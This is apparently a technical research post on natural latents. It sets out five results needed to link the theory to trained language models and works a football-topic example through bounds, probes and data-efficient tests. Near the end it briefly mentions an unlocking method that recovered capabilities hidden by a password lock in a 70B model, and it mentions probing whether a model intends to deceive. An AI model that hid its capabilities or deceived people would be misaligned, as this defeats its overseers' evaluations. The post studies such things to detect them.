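Five results would connect the theorems to trained networks: an error bound that doesn't grow with the length of the input, a guarantee that holds despite the differences between real models, a theorem about what training produces, a theorem about how simply a concept can be read from activations, and a test that works with a realistic amount of data. For a concept that people can already label, the guarantee and the test are nearly achievable now. The theorem about what training produces is the furthest from completion.

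A single example can run through all five. Suppose language model A writes 1,000-token documents, half of them about football. $X_1$ is the first 500 tokens and $X_2$ is the rest. A fixed classifier decides whether each half is about football. $T$ is its verdict on the first half and $S$ is its verdict on the second, and the two differ in 0.5% of documents. A researcher wants to show that another model, B, has encoded $T$ by the time it has processed the first half. If she accepts 5% mistakes, at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about $T$ may remain. The topic doesn't have to be a natural latent. It only has to be redundant, because any mediator in B then determines it. (Wentworth and Lorell do not work through this case, and the calculations are new unless a source is named.)

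### A bound that does not grow with the document

Let B be a transformer, and let $\Lambda$ be its activation vector at the last token of the first half. The mediation error of $\Lambda$ is a sum with one term for each token of the second half:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)=\sum_j \delta_j.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the number of bits that the first half adds to the prediction of token $j$, given $\Lambda$ and the earlier tokens of the second half.

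The theorem would assume that $\delta_j\le c/j^a$ for some $a$ greater than 1. It would conclude that the total error is at most $ca/(a-1)$, however long the second half is. With $c=0.02$ bits, the totals are:

| Exponent $a$ | Error over 500 tokens | Error over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 12.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 2,000 |

Showing that real text meets the condition is harder than the arithmetic. Text probably meets it if the two halves of a document share a fixed set of facts, since the second half soon reveals them and the first half then adds no information. If the halves of longer documents share more facts, the condition probably fails, because names and events from the first half would keep turning up in the second. The researcher could refute the assumption by measuring $\delta_j$ and finding that it levels off.

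If the condition held, she could measure the error on short documents and rely on the result for long ones. If it did not hold, a vector that looks like a good mediator over 500 tokens might leave 12.6 bits unexplained over 100,000. The topic contains only one bit, so the theorem would then guarantee nothing about the topic.

### Models that disagree by hundreds of bits

If B is a recurrent network instead, its state after the first half mediates exactly in B's own predictions. A problem remains because A wrote the documents, and A's predictions differ from B's.

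Wentworth and Lorell prove a rule called factorization transfer in their appendix. If a pattern of independence holds exactly in one distribution, it holds in any other to within the KL divergence between them. B's state therefore mediates in A's documents to within the divergence between A and B. The rule is consistent with the counterexample of the channel that copies or scrambles, because Bob's empty latent there mediated only approximately. Its tiny error under his own distribution became an enormous one under Alice's.

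The rule is valid, but the bound is far too large here. Kishino and colleagues estimate that even two models that differ only in their random seed diverge by about 0.1 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 400 bits for one of these 1,000-token documents, while the topic carries only one bit of information.

Most of those 400 bits probably concern wording. The researcher can ignore the wording by comparing only what the two models predict about the topic of the second half. Let $P$ be A's distribution and $Q$ be B's, and define

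$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P(S\mid X_1)\,\|\,Q(S\mid X_1))\big],$$

where the average is over first halves written by A. If $\Lambda$ is B's state, then

$$H(T\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\kappa+H(T\mid S).$$

The proof has two steps.

1. The uncertainty about $T$ given $\Lambda$ is the part that learning $S$ would remove plus the part that would remain. What remains is at most $H(T\mid S)$. What $S$ removes is at most $I(X_1;S\mid\Lambda)$, because $T$ is computed from $X_1$.
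2. B's forecast of $S$ depends on the first half only through $\Lambda$. So someone who knows only $\Lambda$ can use B's forecast, and will do worse than A's forecast by $\kappa$ bits on average. $I(X_1;S\mid\Lambda)$ is the smallest loss that any forecast based on $\Lambda$ can have relative to A's, so it is at most $\kappa$.

Suppose that, after any first half, A assigns a 99.5% probability to the topic staying the same and B assigns 98%. Then $\kappa$ is 0.012 bits, $H(T\mid S)$ is 0.045 bits, and the bound is 0.057 bits. The best possible guess of the topic from B's state will be wrong at most 2.9% of the time. This calculation doesn't use the document's length or the 400 bits.

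Now suppose B's training text had its paragraphs shuffled between documents, so B gives even odds whatever the first half is about. Then $\kappa$ is 0.955 bits and the bound is exactly one bit, which guarantees nothing. This is correct, because keeping track of the topic would not help B predict the second half.

The same argument covers every redundant concept, labeled or not, for which the two models make similar forecasts. A general result would therefore assume that $\kappa$ is small for every feature of the second half that, say, a small probe could compute. This assumption excludes the channel, where Alice and Bob disagree by about a bit on each bit of the output. Whether real models meet the condition has to be tested, and one feature that both treat as redundant but forecast very differently would show that they don't. If B is a transformer and $\Lambda$ only approximately mediates,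 the researcher also has to measure the mediation error on A's text, since the channel shows that a tiny error on B's own text doesn't guarantee a small one on A's.

### What training would have to produce

The forecast comparison applies to one trained model at a time. Researchers need a theorem about training to draw conclusions about models nobody has examined.

Dalla Riva (2026) gives a partial result in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. For any encoding of the hidden state of the world, the lowest achievable next-token loss is an unavoidable part plus an excess, which takes the form of a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The excess is zero exactly when the encoding separates all the states that the training data distinguish. So a model that encodes football and cookery documents identically has excess loss whenever the two require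 different next-word predictions.

This describes the best possible predictor but doesn't establish that training finds it. It also doesn't favour natural latents over a complete copy of the text, since a copy preserves every distinction and has no excess either.

Carrying the topic across the midpoint reduces the loss only slightly. $T$ contains one bit, so knowing it can reduce the total loss on the second half by at most one bit. At three bits per token, that total is about 1,500 bits, so the reduction is less than 0.1%. Learning the secret parity rule described earlier would reduce the loss by a similarly small amount, and a network would almost certainly fail to learn that rule.

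The topic should still be much easier to learn than the parity, because a network can learn it gradually. A commenter on John Wentworth's 2025 plan argues that the number of training steps grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece of the solution that must be in place before the loss falls at all. The commenter had not worked this out mathematically or tested it. By this argument, a 120-part solution that the network can assemble from pieces of 50, 50 and 30 takes about as long to learn as its largest piece, instead of exponentially longer. The pieces are small for the topic, because each football word improves the forecast a little by itself.

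This suggests proving a theorem that assumes a network can build a good forecast of $S$ from pieces of limited size, each of which lowers the loss by some minimum amount. The theorem would conclude that, given a stated number of documents and training steps, 99% of random starting points lead to a network with $\kappa$ below 0.02 bits. Anyone could try to refute it by training a few hundred small networks under those conditions and counting how many have $\kappa$ of 0.02 bits or more.

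The theory would also have to predict *which* redundant information a network keeps. Robert Adragna, who worked on agent foundations as a fellow at Dovetail, points out that any dataset contains a huge number of natural latents. Ten dogs, for example, form 1,013 groups of two or more, and the dogs in each group have something in common. The two halves of a document likewise share a language, author, period, register and topic. If the theorem only guaranteed that a network learns some of these latents, a researcher couldn't conclude that the network had learned the one she cares about.

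### How simply the topic can be read

The bound of 0.057 bits means that B's state determines the topic with few mistakes. The bound would also hold if the state were a scrambled copy of the first half. The researcher could use an encoding theorem to find out whether a simple probe is enough.

For the last layer of a language model, a modest version follows from the architecture. Nielsen and colleagues write such a model as an embedding $f(x)$ of the text so far and a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token, with the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. It follows that

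$$\log\frac{p(\text{goal}\mid x)}{p(\text{piano}\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{goal})-g(\text{piano})\big).$$

The left side is a contrast between two predictions, and the right side is a reading along one direction. If a topic reliably shifts such a contrast, the topic can be detected by reading along that direction.

To make "reliably" exact, suppose the average reading for football documents is a distance $m$ above a cutoff, the average for other documents is $m$ below it, and the readings in each group have standard deviation $s$. By Cantelli's inequality, the cutoff misclassifies at most $s^2/(s^2+m^2)$ of the documents, whatever the shape of the distribution. To guarantee at most 5% mistakes, $m$ has to be about 4.4 times $s$. A single pair of words probably won't achieve this, because the word just before the midpoint affects the next-token probabilities more than the topic does. Averaging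 over many football words might help.

A fuller theorem would cover earlier layers and concepts that don't affect the next token. Given assumptions about the architecture and training data, it would show that any redundant concept the model forecasts well can be read from one or a few directions. A model that forecasts the topic accurately while the best linear probe fails would be a counterexample. Without such a theorem, a failed linear probe wouldn't show that B lacks the concept.

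After finding the right direction in A, she could use Nielsen and colleagues' linear map to carry it over to B if the two models made identical predictions and each model's vectors spanned the whole space. The second condition is mild for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and only thousands of dimensions. But real models are not identical, and *Nature vs. Nurture*, a study of image models, found limits to how well linear adapters can translate between their embeddings. The title attributes those limits to differences in architecture and training, so an encoding theorem may have to specify both.

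### A test with a realistic amount of data

Mediation between full passages is hard to certify, but the bound on the topic contains only two quantities, and the researcher can estimate both. She estimates $H(T\mid S)$ by counting how often the topic changes between halves. With 100,000 documents, she would know this term to within about 0.005 bits at 99% confidence.

To estimate $\kappa$, she uses each model to generate 1,000 continuations of each of 1,000 first halves, then classifies the continuations. This requires generating about a billion tokens, which is feasible for small models. The estimate should be within about 0.01 bits of $\kappa$, provided that B rarely assigns a tiny probability to the actual topic. Even with both margins added, the bound stays below her limit of 0.1 bits.

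With a general test, researchers would know in advance how many documents they need. The test would accept latents whose errors are below one threshold and reject those whose errors are above a higher one, with a known error rate. It should fail the model trained on shuffled paragraphs and pass one trained on documents with a planted topic. If it got either of these wrong, researchers couldn't trust it on concepts nobody has labelled.

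For football, it would still be simpler to train a probe on B's state using the classifier's labels. For a concept without labels, a researcher has no classifier and has to search for features of one half that can be predicted from the other. A test would have to account for the size of that search.

### Does the theory need these links first?

*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, a November 2025 post by Wentworth, divides explanations of shared concepts into guarantees of translation (such as natural latents), facts about the environment (such as chaos in a gas), and facts about how minds are built. Ideally, he wants all three approaches to identify the same concepts. An ideal result about minds would prove that many architectures, under many training pressures and goals, arrive at equivalent internal representations. That result would combine the learning theorem with much of the encoding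 theorem, though Wentworth and Lorell are not working through a list like this one.

His candidate argument is that the great majority of parameter settings with low loss use the same internal interfaces, though he adds that this may not be true. Even if it is, training need not end at a typical setting, because it moves in small steps from a starting point. A commenter on the post worries instead that human concepts combine differently in different contexts and so may not correspond to any fixed interface in a network.

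Wentworth's 2025 plan has two branches. On the environment side, the next questions are why technical diagrams so often consist of boxes joined by wires, where high-level laws come from, and how to generate a detailed state that fits a high-level summary. On the mind side, he wants to learn how networks encode patterns without first knowing what the patterns are, which he calls "wide open". Progress there could lead to the learning and encoding theorems. The plan does not address long inputs or models that predict differently.

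John Wentworth wants the theory settled first because he thinks engineering works well where the theoretical foundations are already solid, and trial and error fails unless theory has narrowed the search. In his 2024 update, he adds that researchers can't say much useful about a network's representations until they know what kinds of patterns the world contains. Sparse features are one kind, and probably far from the only one.

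On this view, the theory can get feedback from physical systems and doesn't need networks for it. He and Lorell spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, where natural latents might indicate which summaries a simulator should keep at each scale. A much faster simulator would be impressive evidence for the theory, but the project had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024.

The claim about engineering is historically too strong. Newcomen and Watt built working steam engines decades before Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824, and he was trying to explain engines that already existed. Neural networks are another case where engineering came before theory.

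Interpretability has also progressed without natural latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool for turning a model's activations into text, after several years of work on sparse autoencoders and other tools. PIRAMID, a research group that draws on statistical physics, reported in 2026 that one of its methods used fewer than 64 prompts to recover 85% of the performance that a password lock had hidden in a 70-billion-parameter model. These results weaken the claim that useful work has to wait for the theory, though they don't refute the theory itself.

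Some critics doubt there is a single theory to find. One commenter on the 2025 plan thinks Wentworth and Lorell generalised too quickly from a few examples and grouped together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. Another compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. *An Ontology of Representations*, a sceptical post from February 2026, calls the idea that every capable mind will find the same natural structure "seductive".

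Even without any of the five results, the theory can suggest where to look. Suppose the researcher has found two easily interpreted directions in B, one that tracks the topic and one that tracks the last word before the midpoint. Only the topic can be recovered from the second half, which she can check with one probe, so under the theory she would study the topic direction first. But she would be relying on a hunch that redundant information matters most, and that hunch can be wrong. For example, she may care a great deal about whether a model intends its next sentence to deceive, even if nothing in the rest of the document reveals it.

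So researchers can already use the theory to design experiments, but its guarantee can't support a claim about a network until the relevant links have been established. This matters because the guarantee is the main reason to prefer natural latents to ordinary probing. The argument that theory must come first is weakest for the experiments that are easiest to run. PIRAMID's plan is to prove statements in simplified models, work out what statistics they imply, and look for those statistics in realistic networks. Its proposed tests include training a network on a known logical circuit and trying to recover the gates. A similar plan for natural latents would start with the test suggested earlier, training small networks on data with a known natural latent, and then make that latent harder to learn until the networks stop representing it.
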